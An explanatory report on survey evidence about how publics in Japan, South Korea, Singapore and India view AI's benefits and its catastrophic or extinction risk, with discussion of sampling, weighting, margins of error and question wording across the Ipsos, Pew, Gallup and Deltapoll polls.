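# Public opinion polling on AI benefits and catastrophic risk in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India

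## The surveys, the four countries and the claim to be tested

Since at least 2018, polling organisations have asked people in many countries what they expect from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that write text, recognise pictures and do other work that used to need a person. Most questions concern everyday life, such as whether AI products are useful, whether they make people nervous and what will happen to jobs. Many of these surveys cover Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India, and commentators often cite the results to argue that people in Asia welcome AI and discount the risk that it could wipe out humanity.

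South Korea gives reason to doubt that a public with little general worry about AI will also be unconcerned about extinction risk. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that, of 25 countries, South Korea had the smallest share of people who were mainly worried about AI. Yet in the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023), South Koreans were the most likely of nine publics to agree that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

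### Catastrophe, extinction and a sentence from 2023

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a pandemic or a war. For example, someone might use an AI system to design a biological weapon, or people might lose control of a system that keeps acting against their wishes. Extinction risk is the extreme case, the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI, lists catastrophic damage, loss of control and human extinction as separate items. Pollsters also have good reason to ask about them separately, because a person can fear an engineered epidemic or an AI system that nobody can switch off and still expect humanity to survive.

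The best-known wording on extinction comes from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the technique behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no estimate of how likely extinction is, no date and no account of how it would happen, so people with very different expectations could sign it. In October 2023 Deltapoll, a British polling company, put nearly the same words to members of the public.

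### Who has polled the four countries

The four countries are very different places to run a survey. Singapore is a city-state of about six million people. India has more than 1.4 billion people, who speak dozens of languages, and many of them have no regular internet access. Japan, South Korea and Singapore are rich countries where a web survey can reach most adults, though it reaches the oldest less well.

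Much of the evidence comes from six surveys. The market research company Ipsos runs two of them. One is its yearly AI Monitor, whose latest methods Ipsos (2026) explains in a technical note to the Indian results. The other is *Our Life With AI*, a study for Google, whose findings Ipsos (2026) summarises separately. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American institute, asked about AI in its Global Attitudes Survey of spring 2025. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) has the largest sample, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on it for figures about AI at work. Public First, a British research firm, polled 15 countries, and GZERO Media (2026) reported the results in June. Deltapoll ran its survey for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, shortly before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety.

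| Survey and sponsor | Latest wave | Interview method | Sample | Which of the four | Known question on loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Monitor, Ipsos | March–April 2026 | Online | 23,532 in 32 countries; about 1,000 each in Japan and India, 500 each in South Korea and Singapore | All | None |
| *Our Life With AI*, Ipsos for Google | September–October 2025 | Online | About 21,000 in 21 countries, roughly 1,000 in each | All | None |
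| Global Attitudes Survey, Pew Research Center, from Poushter and colleagues | January–April 2025; newer results came out in September 2026 | Telephone in Japan and South Korea, face to face in India | 28,333 in the 24 countries outside the US | Japan, South Korea, India | None |
| Trust study, University of Melbourne and KPMG | Published 2025 | Online | 48,340 in 47 countries | All | None |
| Public First, from GZERO Media | Published June 2026 | Not reported | More than 18,000 in 15 countries | Japan, Singapore, India | Loss of control |
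| Deltapoll for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | October 2023 | Online | 10,163 in nine countries; 1,137 in Japan, 1,142 in South Korea, 1,134 in Singapore | Japan, South Korea, Singapore | Both |

In the last column of the table, only the Deltapoll row has evidence on extinction. Deltapoll's fieldwork is three years old and took place in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, but not India. Anyone who claims that Indians discount extinction risk is therefore inferring it from answers to other questions.

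Wider searches turn up little more. In August 2025, Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of survey questions, held 13 items on extinction or catastrophic risk, from ten countries and three organisations. If Deltapoll's survey is among them, it alone accounts for nine of the ten countries. AI Impacts' *Surveys of public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue last updated in January 2024, has one entry under Asian surveys, a Japanese poll by Kyodo News on regulating chatbots. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* reviews the research, concentrating on North America and Europe, and cautions against generalising from those regions.

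Newer and larger surveys cover other subjects. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents Pew's latest round, which covers 37 countries and focuses on jobs and inequality. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) gives results from Gallup, the American polling company, also for 37 countries. Gallup has also added questions about AI to its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) explains that these questions concern awareness, use and feelings such as worry. The World Risk Poll, sponsored by the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, includes a question on whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people, but respondents who answer "harm" could mean anything from job loss to human extinction.

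### Samples, weights and margins

A thousand interviews can describe a nation of millions if the pollster picks the thousand well. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The pollster might dial telephone numbers at random, or choose districts at random and send interviewers door to door. For its panel in the United States, Pew posts invitations to a random set of addresses and, in each household, selects the adult with the next birthday. A person's interest in technology therefore has no effect on whether they are invited, but people still choose whether to reply. Poushter and colleagues give a cumulative response rate of 3% for that panel, which accounts for people who ignored the letter, declined to join or dropped out later.

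An opt-in online panel is a pool of people who have signed up to answer web surveys, usually for small rewards. The company sets quotas for groups such as women over 50 or men in the north, and sends out invitations until it has filled them. This is quick and fairly cheap, which is why Ipsos can cover 32 countries in two weeks. However, nobody can calculate a given citizen's chance of taking part, and citizens who never go online have no chance at all.

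Pollsters then correct either kind of sample by weighting. Suppose that women are half of a country's adults but only 40% of the people interviewed. The pollster counts each woman's answers 1.25 times (50 divided by 40) and each man's 0.83 times (50 divided by 60), so that women and men each make up half of the weighted sample. Weighting works only if the pollster knows the trait in question and the people in the sample resemble those of the same kind who are missing from it. It cannot correct for a group with no members in the sample. In India, Ipsos (2026) conducted its 1,000 interviews only in "NCCS A", the top tier of a scheme that Indian market researchers use to sort households by education and possessions. Weighting could not make those interviews represent the opinion of Indian villagers.

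The margin of error expresses how far a result may stray from the truth through the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 1,000 people and an even split, *p* is 0.5 and the square root is √(0.25 / 1,000), or 0.0158. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, so the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points either way. If the pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true share. With 500 people, the size of the Ipsos samples in Singapore and South Korea, the margin grows to 4.4 points. The margin on the difference between two such countries is larger, about 6 points, because both figures can be off. A gap of 5 points between Singaporeans and South Koreans could therefore easily be due to chance.

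Weighting widens these margins because some people's answers count more than others'. The formula gives 1.6 points for Pew's American sample of 3,605 people in March 2025, but Pew reports 1.9, about what a simple random sample of 2,700 would give. The formula also assumes random selection. A pollster can apply it to an opt-in panel, but the result is meaningful only if the volunteers happen to answer as a random sample would. The margin also leaves out errors from a badly worded question or a clumsy translation, which can be much larger than 3 points.

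### Four readings of the claim

The claim that "Asian publics discount extinction risk" could mean that people think extinction is unlikely, rank it low among their concerns, do not raise it unprompted, or accept the risk for the sake of AI's benefits. Evidence for one of these meanings may not support another.

To learn whether people think extinction is improbable, a pollster has to ask how likely it is, preferably within a stated period, and has to name extinction instead of "harm" or "danger". Pollsters have done this in the West. Public First has asked British adults for a probability, according to *Polls and surveys*, a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. The American poll behind The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) asked a direct question, apparently without requesting a number. Numerical answers can be hard to interpret because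 some respondents choose 50% to mean that they have no idea.

People's estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction don't show how much priority they would give to preventing it. A person who puts the chance at 1% may still want governments to work on it, much as people insure houses that they do not expect to burn down. Another may think it quite likely and still put it behind inflation, because it seems far off or because nobody appears able to prevent it. The right test would have people rank extinction from AI against other problems, or divide a fixed budget among them. Agreement with the 2023 statement is weaker evidence, because the same respondent can call AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change priorities without choosing among them. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compares possible causes of human extinction,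 but it orders them by likelihood and covers Western countries only. Public First came nearer for Japan, Singapore and India when it had people pick their top concerns for the next five years, but the item was AI development as a whole rather than extinction.

Whether people raise extinction unprompted is a question of salience, or how readily a concern comes to mind. To measure it, a pollster must ask an open question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", before mentioning any particular danger, and then count the answers. While preparing for the World Poll, Gallup's interviewers asked 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the UK what AI meant to them, and the replies were generally about chatbots. Later in the interviews, on a question about hope and worry, a South African participant volunteered the fear that "This thing is gonna kill us", as Lau and Nugroho report.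 It is harder to interpret an answer that doesn't mention extinction. The person may think extinction improbable, or may think of AI as a chatbot and never have considered whether it could end humanity.

The idea that people accept the risk for the benefits fits poorly with the idea that they think it improbable, since nobody has to accept a danger they don't believe in. It is also the hardest version of the claim to test. A pollster would need to state both the benefit and the risk, such as cures for most diseases and a one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction this century, ask whether development should go ahead, and then vary the odds to find the point at which people withdraw their support. None of the six surveys is known to include such a question. The AI Monitor's question on whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks is a poor substitute, because a respondent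 can answer it by weighing time saved at work against lost privacy, without thinking about extinction.

Every version of the claim also implies that people elsewhere feel differently, because it calls the attitude distinctively Asian. Testing it requires asking the same question, in equivalent words, in both Asian and Western countries. Deltapoll asked about the extinction statement in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and six Western countries.

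## Online panel surveys: the Ipsos AI Monitor and the Google-Ipsos study

In the latest AI Monitor, conducted in spring 2026, people in Asia and Latin America were on average more likely than others to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans were more likely to feel nervous about it (Ipsos, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, 2026). Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India fit this pattern to very different degrees.

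### Benefits, excitement and nervousness

Between 20 March and 3 April 2026, Ipsos showed respondents several statements about "products and services using AI", including that they have more benefits than drawbacks, that they make the respondent excited, and that they make the respondent nervous. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each.

| Products and services using AI... | India | Singapore | South Korea | Japan |
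|---|---|---|---|---|
| have more benefits than drawbacks | 80 | 68 | 67 | 50 |
| make me excited | 79 | 61 | 74 | 47 |
| make me nervous | 63 | 58 | 40 | 31 |

The 32-country average on the first statement was 55%. Indians were 25 points above it, Singaporeans and South Koreans 12 or 13 points above, and the Japanese 5 points below. The Indian figure covers a minority of the population, whom Ipsos (2026) calls "affluent Indian online consumers".

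About two-thirds of people in both Singapore and South Korea saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, but Singaporeans were 18 percentage points more likely to feel nervous about it, a gap far too large to be due to chance. How anxious each public was therefore could not be inferred from its view of the benefits alone.

Excitement and nervousness also overlap. In India the two shares add up to 142%, so at least 42% of respondents agreed with both statements. By the same arithmetic, at least 19% of Singaporeans and 14% of South Koreans were both excited and nervous. In Japan the shares add up to only 78%, so at least 22% of respondents agreed with neither. Japan's low nervousness accompanies low excitement and may be partly due to how few Japanese people use AI. In the Google study, 46% of Japanese respondents had used an AI tool in the past year, the lowest share in 21 countries.

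The statement on nervousness does not specify what respondents are nervous about. They might be thinking of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, a camera that recognises faces or a machine that escapes human control. The words "products and services" suggest the first two.

### Work, the economy and disinformation

The AI Monitor also asks whether AI will make various things better or worse over the next three to five years, including the time people need to get things done, the national economy, the job market, the respondent's own job and the amount of disinformation online. Workers estimate how likely AI is to replace their current job.

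South Koreans expect AI to save them time and improve the economy, but few expect it to improve the job market. These views are consistent if they think companies will produce more with fewer staff. A general question about benefits can reveal little about such differences, because a person who expects fewer jobs can still agree that AI products do more good than harm.

More than 83% of Indian respondents told Ipsos that AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with an average of 62% of workers across the 32 countries. Indian respondents were more cautious about AI in politics and in anything that shapes public opinion, such as writing news.

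No question in the AI Monitor concerns catastrophe, and the remaining ones stay close to everyday life. For instance, Ipsos asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its environmental costs (49% agreed on average) and whether people would trust a chatbot less if advertisers influenced its answers (46% said they would).

### What Google paid Ipsos to ask

Google, which sells AI products including the Gemini chatbot, commissioned *Our Life With AI*. Outside the United States, Ipsos (2026) drew the samples from its own and partners' panels and by "river sampling", which means inviting people while they browse other websites. Ipsos reports an uncertainty of plus or minus 5.3 percentage points for each country after allowing for the weights, so two countries need to differ by about 7 or 8 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

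A sponsor can influence what the public learns from a poll without tampering with the answers, by choosing the questions and which results to publicise. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) presents the study as evidence that people now treat AI as a practical tool for learning, work and daily life. The results for the four countries, in percentages, are less uniform than this suggests.

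| Answer | India | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | 21-country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used an AI tool in the past year | 86 | 72 | 72 | 46 | 66 |
| More excited than concerned about AI | 69 | 56 | 65 | 44 | 53 |
| "People like me" are likely to benefit | 82 | 78 | 73 | 52 | 67 |
| AI will change the economy for the better within five years | 54 | 57 | 68 | 57 | 45 |
| AI at work will create jobs and help workers | 63 | 57 | 63 | 69 | 50 |
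| Advancing science matters more than protecting industries | 46 | 53 | 70 | 67 | 58 |

On jobs, this study seems to contradict the AI Monitor. Here 63% of South Koreans took the hopeful view, but few in the Monitor expected a better job market. The difference probably comes from the answer choices. The Monitor's item is about the job market alone, while respondents in the Google study had to choose between two broader descriptions. In one, AI creates new jobs and new ways of working and ultimately helps workers; in the other, it eliminates jobs, disrupts industries and ultimately hurts them. A South Korean who expects fewer vacancies but easier work for those in employment might well choose the first.

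Other answers in the Google study are closer to the Monitor's gloomier result. In South Korea, 23% said they would have to find an entirely new industry or role within five years because of AI, compared with an average of 16%. In India, 31% said so, the highest share of the 21 countries. Indians were also split almost evenly on whether most affected workers would adapt (49%) or find their skills and jobs obsolete (51%). So many Indians who expect AI to help workers overall also expect it to make the skills and jobs of a large number of them obsolete.

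The last row of the table comes from a question asking which was more important, "fostering advancements in science, medicine, and other fields through AI innovation" or "protecting industries that may be impacted by AI through AI regulation". Overall, respondents preferred science by 58% to 41%, which Ipsos listed among the study's key findings. South Koreans and the Japanese preferred science by more than two to one, and Singaporeans leaned slightly that way. Indians chose protection by 54% to 46%, the largest share for protection in the study, even though they were among the most enthusiastic users of AI.

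This question is a poor measure of how people feel about regulating AI for safety. Both options combine two ideas, and the only regulation offered is meant to protect industries from disruption. Someone who wants new medicines and also wants the government to test powerful AI systems before release has no good answer. The 70% of South Koreans who chose science were rejecting protection for threatened industries, and their answers don't show whether they would reject safety rules.

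### The same feelings under different questions

The Google study also shows how much a country's apparent mood depends on the question. In the AI Monitor, only 31% of Japanese respondents said that AI products made them nervous, the lowest figure among the four countries. In the Google study, 55% of Japanese respondents said they were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its possibilities. Respondents had to lean one way or the other, and the question mentioned risks explicitly and was about AI in general rather than products and services. Any of these differences could have brought out concern that the Monitor's question did not capture.

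South Korea has a similar gap between the two surveys. In the Monitor, 74% of South Koreans agreed that AI products excited them. The Google study asked respondents to pick up to three emotions, from a list of 13, that described how they felt about AI in five years' time. Only 11% of South Koreans picked "excited", while 24% picked "scared", slightly above the average of 21%. Their most common choices were "interested" (54%) and "hopeful" (38%). The low figure for excitement may partly reflect the Korean word that Ipsos used, or the fact that respondents had a dozen other emotions to choose from.

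Respondents in the Google study also rated eight specific concerns from 1 (not at all concerning) to 10 (extremely concerning). The average score for criminals and other bad actors using AI for harmful and illegal activities was 7.5 across all countries, 7.4 in Singapore, 7.1 in South Korea and 6.7 in both Japan and India. Scores for harmful online content, including scams, deepfakes and disinformation, were similar, at 7.4 in Singapore and 6.6 in India and Japan. People in India and Japan were less concerned than those elsewhere, but their scores were still above the middle of the scale.

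Most people answering the item on bad actors probably have fraud or hacking in mind, and the wording gives them no reason to consider catastrophic risks.

Ratings of AI's promise also count against the idea of uniform Asian optimism. Respondents used a similar scale to score the prospect of faster progress in science and medicine, one of AI's most widely advertised benefits, and none of the four countries exceeded the average of 7.1. India and Singapore matched it, South Korea scored 7.0, and Japan scored 6.6, tied with the United States for the lowest score.

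### The destruction of humanity by 2050

Near the end of the Google study's questionnaire, Ipsos asked how likely it was that, by 2050, "AI results in the destruction of humanity". The table of surveys in the previous section wrongly lists no extinction question for this study. The answers are direct evidence on whether people think extinction is improbable, and they cover India, which Deltapoll left out. The table below gives them as percentages, with the United States and Germany for comparison.

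| AI destroys humanity by 2050 | India | Singapore | South Korea | Japan | United States | Germany | 21-country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely likely | 19 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Very likely | 27 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Somewhat likely | 25 | 37 | 44 | 41 | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Not very likely | 14 | 24 | 26 | 25 | 26 | 31 | 24 |
| Not at all likely | 10 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
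| Don't know | 4 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

Adding up the three "likely" answers gives 71% in India, 58% in South Korea, 57% in Singapore and 54% in Japan. All four were among the top six of the 21 countries, along with South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The average was 48%, and the figure was 44% in the United States and 27% in Germany. These results are evidence against the idea that Asian publics find extinction from AI less plausible than Western publics do.

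The ranking changes, however, if only "very likely" and "extremely likely" count. India is still first, at 46%. Singapore drops to 20%, slightly below the average of 22%. South Korea falls to 14% and Japan to 13%, and only Germany is lower than Japan. South Koreans are therefore unusually inclined to think AI may destroy humanity, but unusually few of them think it at least very likely.

Many South Koreans and Japanese said an AI disaster by 2050 was "somewhat likely", which is the mildest of the three "likely" answers and also the middle of the five-point scale. Someone with no firm view who picks the middle point is therefore counted among those who expect disaster. There are signs that this happened. Ipsos also asked whether AI would create abundance, strengthen the economy and become embedded in everyday life by 2050. On all four questions, including the one about disaster, between 41%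 and 48% of Japanese and South Koreans chose "somewhat likely", compared with an average across countries of 26% to 35%. Some of the apparent fear in those two countries therefore probably reflects a habit of choosing the middle answer.

Setting aside the middle answers, the Japanese and South Koreans look about as sceptical as Americans and much less sceptical than Germans. In Germany, people who chose one of the two "unlikely" answers outnumbered those who chose "very" or "extremely" likely by about five to one. In Japan and South Korea the ratio was roughly two and a half to one, close to that in the United States. The habit of choosing the middle answer therefore cannot fully explain why the two publics differ from Germans.

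India's result needs a different kind of caution because Indian respondents rated nearly everything likely. 81% expected abundance, 81% a stronger economy and 85% AI embedded in daily life. The share expecting AI to destroy humanity, 71%, was only 14 points below the share expecting everyday AI, compared with an average gap of 33 points across countries. India also had the lowest score of any country on the item about bad actors, which is odd given that its public was the most likely to expect AI to destroy humanity. A general readiness to agree may have inflated the 71%, and the online sample leaves out most of the country. Even so, only a very large correction would make this evidence that Indians dismiss the possibility.

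"Destruction of humanity" most naturally means that everyone dies, but a respondent could take it to mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of what makes people human. "Somewhat likely" might mean a chance of one in ten or one in two. The question also came after the list of eight concerns, so respondents had already been thinking about what could go wrong.

Many of the people who thought destruction likely must also have thought a very good future likely. The abundance item described people living off the benefits of AI, which 81% of respondents in India, 83% in South Korea, 74% in Singapore and 70% in Japan thought at least somewhat likely. Combined with the figures for destruction, these shares mean that at least 52% of respondents in India, 41% in South Korea, 31% in Singapore and 24% in Japan thought both outcomes likely.

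## Nationally representative surveys by the Pew Research Center

In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the spread of AI excited them, worried them or did both equally. Ipsos did not offer the last option in the Google study, but it was the most common answer to Pew's question in Japan, South Korea and India. Pew interviewed people by telephone in Japan and South Korea and face to face in India, aiming to represent all adults, including those who never take web surveys. It did not survey Singapore that year.

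The interviewers explained that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how much people had heard or read about it. They then asked how, overall, "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel". The table gives the percentages for all the answers that Poushter and colleagues report. "No answer" combines people who didn't know with people who refused to answer.

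| Answer | India | Japan | South Korea | United States | 25-country median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Heard or read about AI* | | | | | |
| A lot | 14 | 53 | 21 | 47 | 34 |
| A little | 32 | 36 | 57 | 48 | 47 |
| Nothing at all | 35 | 11 | 21 | 5 | 14 |
| No answer | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Feelings about AI in daily life* | | | | | |
| More excited than concerned | 16 | 16 | 22 | 10 | 16 |
| More concerned than excited | 19 | 28 | 16 | 50 | 34 |
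| Equally concerned and excited | 39 | 55 | 61 | 38 | 42 |
| No answer | 26 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The median is the middle figure when the 25 countries are put in order. It comes from a different country in each row, so the last column need not add up to 100.

### Low concern without much excitement

South Korea and India had the two smallest shares of people who were mainly concerned. Based on such figures, Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* classes both countries, along with Israel and Nigeria, as AI "boosters". This has some basis in South Korea, where 22% were mainly excited and 16% mainly concerned. Israel was the only other country where the mainly excited outnumbered the mainly concerned. But most South Koreans were in neither group, and in India slightly more people were mainly concerned than mainly excited.

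In South Korea, 61% of respondents said they were equally concerned and excited about AI, the largest such share in the survey. Only 38% said they were either more concerned than excited or more excited than concerned, which is why both of those shares could be low. South Korean opinion is therefore better described as ambivalent than optimistic.

South Korea also looks much less unusual if the count includes everyone who was at least as concerned as excited. That group made up 77% of South Koreans and 83% of Japanese, and the median for all 25 countries, calculated the same way, is 81%. South Korea is 4 points below the median on this measure, compared with 18 points below when only people who were more concerned than excited are counted. Japan moves from below the median to slightly above it.

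The answer "equally" also doesn't show how strong the two feelings are. Someone who is both thrilled and frightened could choose it, as could someone who hardly cares either way. People who think AI could bring either abundance or disaster, as many South Koreans did in the Google study, could reasonably tell Pew that they were equally concerned and excited.

Some of the 61% may come from the tendency to choose middle answers that the Google study found in Japan and South Korea, but it is hard to say how much. In Germany, 53% also answered "equally" in Pew's survey, almost as many as in Japan, although Germans had been unusually unlikely to choose the middle answer about the destruction of humanity.

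Removing the middle answer makes a large difference. In the Google study, where respondents had to lean one way, 65% of South Koreans and 44% of Japanese were more excited than concerned, compared with 22% and 16% in Pew's survey. If the same people had answered both questions, about seven in ten of South Korea's ambivalent group and about half of Japan's would have leaned towards excitement. The samples were different, so this is only a rough estimate, but it shows how a mostly undecided public can appear enthusiastic.

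### How much of India's low concern is missing opinion

India's 19% is a share of everyone interviewed, including the 26% who gave no answer, the highest nonresponse rate in the survey. Among the 74% who did answer, 26% were mainly concerned (19 divided by 74). The same adjustment leaves the 25-country median at about 34%, so the gap between India and the median shrinks from 15 points to 8 or 9.

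This assumes that the people who gave no answer would have divided in the same way as the rest. Missing answers could explain the whole gap only if 58% of those people were mainly concerned, a higher share than Pew found in any country. So missing answers probably explain a good part of India's low concern but not all of it. They don't seem to reflect a general reluctance to talk to interviewers, since more than nine in ten Indians said how far they trusted their own country to regulate AI.

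Lack of awareness is a bigger problem. Only 46% of Indians said they had heard at least a little about AI, while 35% had heard nothing and 19% gave no answer. Yet 74% said how AI made them feel. Even if everyone who had heard of AI answered that question, at least 28% of all respondents, more than a third of those who answered, had not reported hearing of AI. They may have known little about it beyond the interviewer's one-sentence description.

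Poushter and colleagues do not break down Indian feelings by awareness. Among Indians who have heard of AI, the share who are mainly concerned could be anywhere from zero, if none of the concerned had heard of it, to 41% (19 divided by 46), if all of them had. The upper limit is above the international median. The 19% of Indians who are mainly concerned is therefore weak evidence that Indians who know about AI are relaxed about it.

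Most Indian respondents in the Google study had used AI tools and were more excited than concerned. In Pew's Indian sample, by contrast, only 16% were more excited than concerned, and more than half had either heard nothing about AI or could not say.

### Age, education and awareness

In Japan, 28% of adults were mainly concerned about AI, but concern was much more common among older people. The share was 38% among those aged 50 and over, 16% among those aged 35 to 49 and 14% among those under 35. The figure for the oldest group was higher than the median for all adults across the 25 countries. In South Korea and India, Pew found no statistically significant difference in concern between the youngest and oldest adults.

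Awareness varied with age in all three countries. The percentages who had heard or read a lot about AI were:

| Age | India | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 19 | 77 | 52 |
| 35–49 | 11 | 65 | 23 |
| 50 and over | 9 | 39 | 6 |

The South Korean figures are surprisingly low. Awareness generally rises with a country's income (the correlation across the survey was 0.81), but South Koreans were less likely than people in any other rich country Pew covered to say they had heard a lot about AI. They also reported hearing much less than the Japanese, even though the Google study found far more users of AI tools in South Korea. This may be because Pew's telephone sample included more older people, few of whom had heard a lot. South Koreans may also have needed to hear more before calling it "a lot", or the Korean phrase may have sounded stronger. The answers measure how informed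 people feel, which may differ from how much they know.

Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Enthusiasts may read more about AI, and well-informed South Koreans are mostly young, so the gap doesn't show that learning about AI makes people enthusiastic. The pattern also doesn't hold between countries, as the Japanese had heard more about AI than South Koreans but were less excited.

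Poushter and colleagues report that less educated people were more likely to be mainly concerned in about half of the 25 countries, but they give no education figures for these three. The education categories also differ by country, so a person who finished upper secondary school counts as more educated in India, a middle-income country, but as less educated in Japan or South Korea.

### The 2019–2020 survey

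Pew had already asked about AI in 20 places between October 2019 and early 2020, and the results contributed to the image of Asia as optimistic about AI. Pew researchers Johnson and Tyson (2020) reported that views were generally more positive among the Asian publics surveyed. In Singapore, 72% called AI a good thing for society, as did 69% in South Korea, according to Brink News' *Asia-Pacific Embraces AI, While Other Countries Remain Wary*. Across all 20 places, a median of 53% called it a good thing and 33% a bad thing, figures repeated in Job Market Monitor's *Global views on AI and Job Automation* (2021).

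In 2019, 69% of South Koreans said the development of AI had been good for society, and in 2025, 22% were more excited than concerned about its growing use in daily life. These figures can't show that enthusiasm collapsed, because the questions were different. In 2019 people judged whether AI had been good or bad for society, while in 2025 they described their own feelings and could also say they were equally excited and concerned. A South Korean who thought AI was good for the country but also worried about it could have answered "good" in 2019 and "equally" in 2025 without changing their mind.

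Pew also changed its description of AI between the 2019 and 2025 surveys. In 2019, it described AI as computer systems "designed to imitate human behaviors", which might bring a humanoid robot to mind. The 2025 description mentioned recognising speech and pictures, which many phones do.

Measuring a trend requires asking the same question each time, as Pew does in its surveys of Americans. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of them were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, compared with 50% a year earlier. The margins of error were 1.8 and 1.6 points, so the margin on the difference is about 2.4 points and the rise could be due to chance.

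### The 2026 wave

Pew surveyed opinion on AI again in 2026, this time including Singapore. Between February and May, Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries outside the United States, including all four considered here. Across the 37 countries in the resulting AI report, a median of 37% were more concerned than excited and 41% felt both equally, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). The median for those more concerned than excited was 3 points higher than in 2025, but the addition of a dozen countries could have changed it even if no one's opinion had changed.

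Opinion in South Korea hardly changed. The Russian news agency АПН's summary of the survey, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), puts the share who were more excited than concerned at 21%, still larger than the share who were mainly concerned. In Japan, concern had grown noticeably among young people, who had been the least worried group a year before. More than half of adults in both Japan and Singapore said they had heard a lot about AI.

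The new questions on jobs and inequality reveal expectations that the general question about feelings can miss. In South Korea, 76% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, tied with Australia for the highest share of any country. South Koreans were also the most likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, at 54%. Yet fewer than 21% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 53% of Australians, the highest share in the survey.

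The News International reports that adults under 35 in Singapore and India were more likely than older adults to fear job losses from AI. Moira Fagan, a Pew researcher, said that people who have heard more about AI are more likely to expect it to eliminate jobs. In 2025, South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were also more excited about it. These findings are compatible if the people who follow AI most closely expect both more benefits and more harm from it.

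## The World Risk Poll question on whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm

For the World Risk Poll, Gallup's interviewers asked whether AI would "mostly help or mostly harm people in this country in the next 20 years", whereas Pew let respondents say that AI excited and worried them equally. In 2021, South Koreans and the Japanese were the most hopeful of the people polled in 121 countries and territories, while people in India's region leaned slightly towards harm.

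### A question about thinking machines

The World Risk Poll is a short set of questions within the Gallup World Poll, a much longer survey that Gallup has run since 2005. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Methodology* (2026), Gallup draws probability samples, usually of at least 1,000 people aged 15 and over, in nearly every country. Interviewers typically telephone people in the richer parts of Asia and visit them at home in most other countries. On a visit, the interviewer follows a set route from a starting address, tries every third household and lets a computer choose which member to interview. Like Pew's, these samples include people who never go online.

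In 2019, AI was the third item in a list of what Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019) called controversial technologies, after genetically modified food and nuclear power. Interviewers described it as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions, often known as artificial intelligence". In 2021, AI had its own question, asked straight after one about riding in a driverless car (Lloyd's Register Foundation, *World Risk Poll 2021*, 2022). In the new description, the machines made decisions "on their own".

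In both years, interviewers told people to say so if they had no opinion. The interviewers could also record "neither" or "don't know", but the 2021 questionnaire puts these answers in brackets, which usually means that interviewers accept them without reading them out.

A machine that makes its own decisions is closer to researchers' concerns about loss of control than the "products and services using AI" in the Ipsos AI Monitor. However, some respondents may have pictured something as ordinary as a factory robot.

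### Results in 2019 and 2021

Gallup interviewed 154,195 people in 142 countries between May 2019 and January 2020, and 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories in 2021. The table gives percentages for the regions that include the four countries, with Northern America for comparison. "No side" combines people who had no opinion, said "neither", didn't know or refused to answer.

| Region | Help, 2019 | Harm, 2019 | No side, 2019 | Help, 2021 | Harm, 2021 | No side, 2021 |
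|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 59 | 11 | 30 | 57 | 13 | 30 |
| Southeastern Asia | 37 | 25 | 38 | 33 | 27 | 40 |
| Southern Asia | 31 | 33 | 36 | 31 | 36 | 33 |
| Northern America | 41 | 47 | 12 | 33 | 34 | 33 |
| World | 41 | 30 | 29 | 39 | 28 | 32 |

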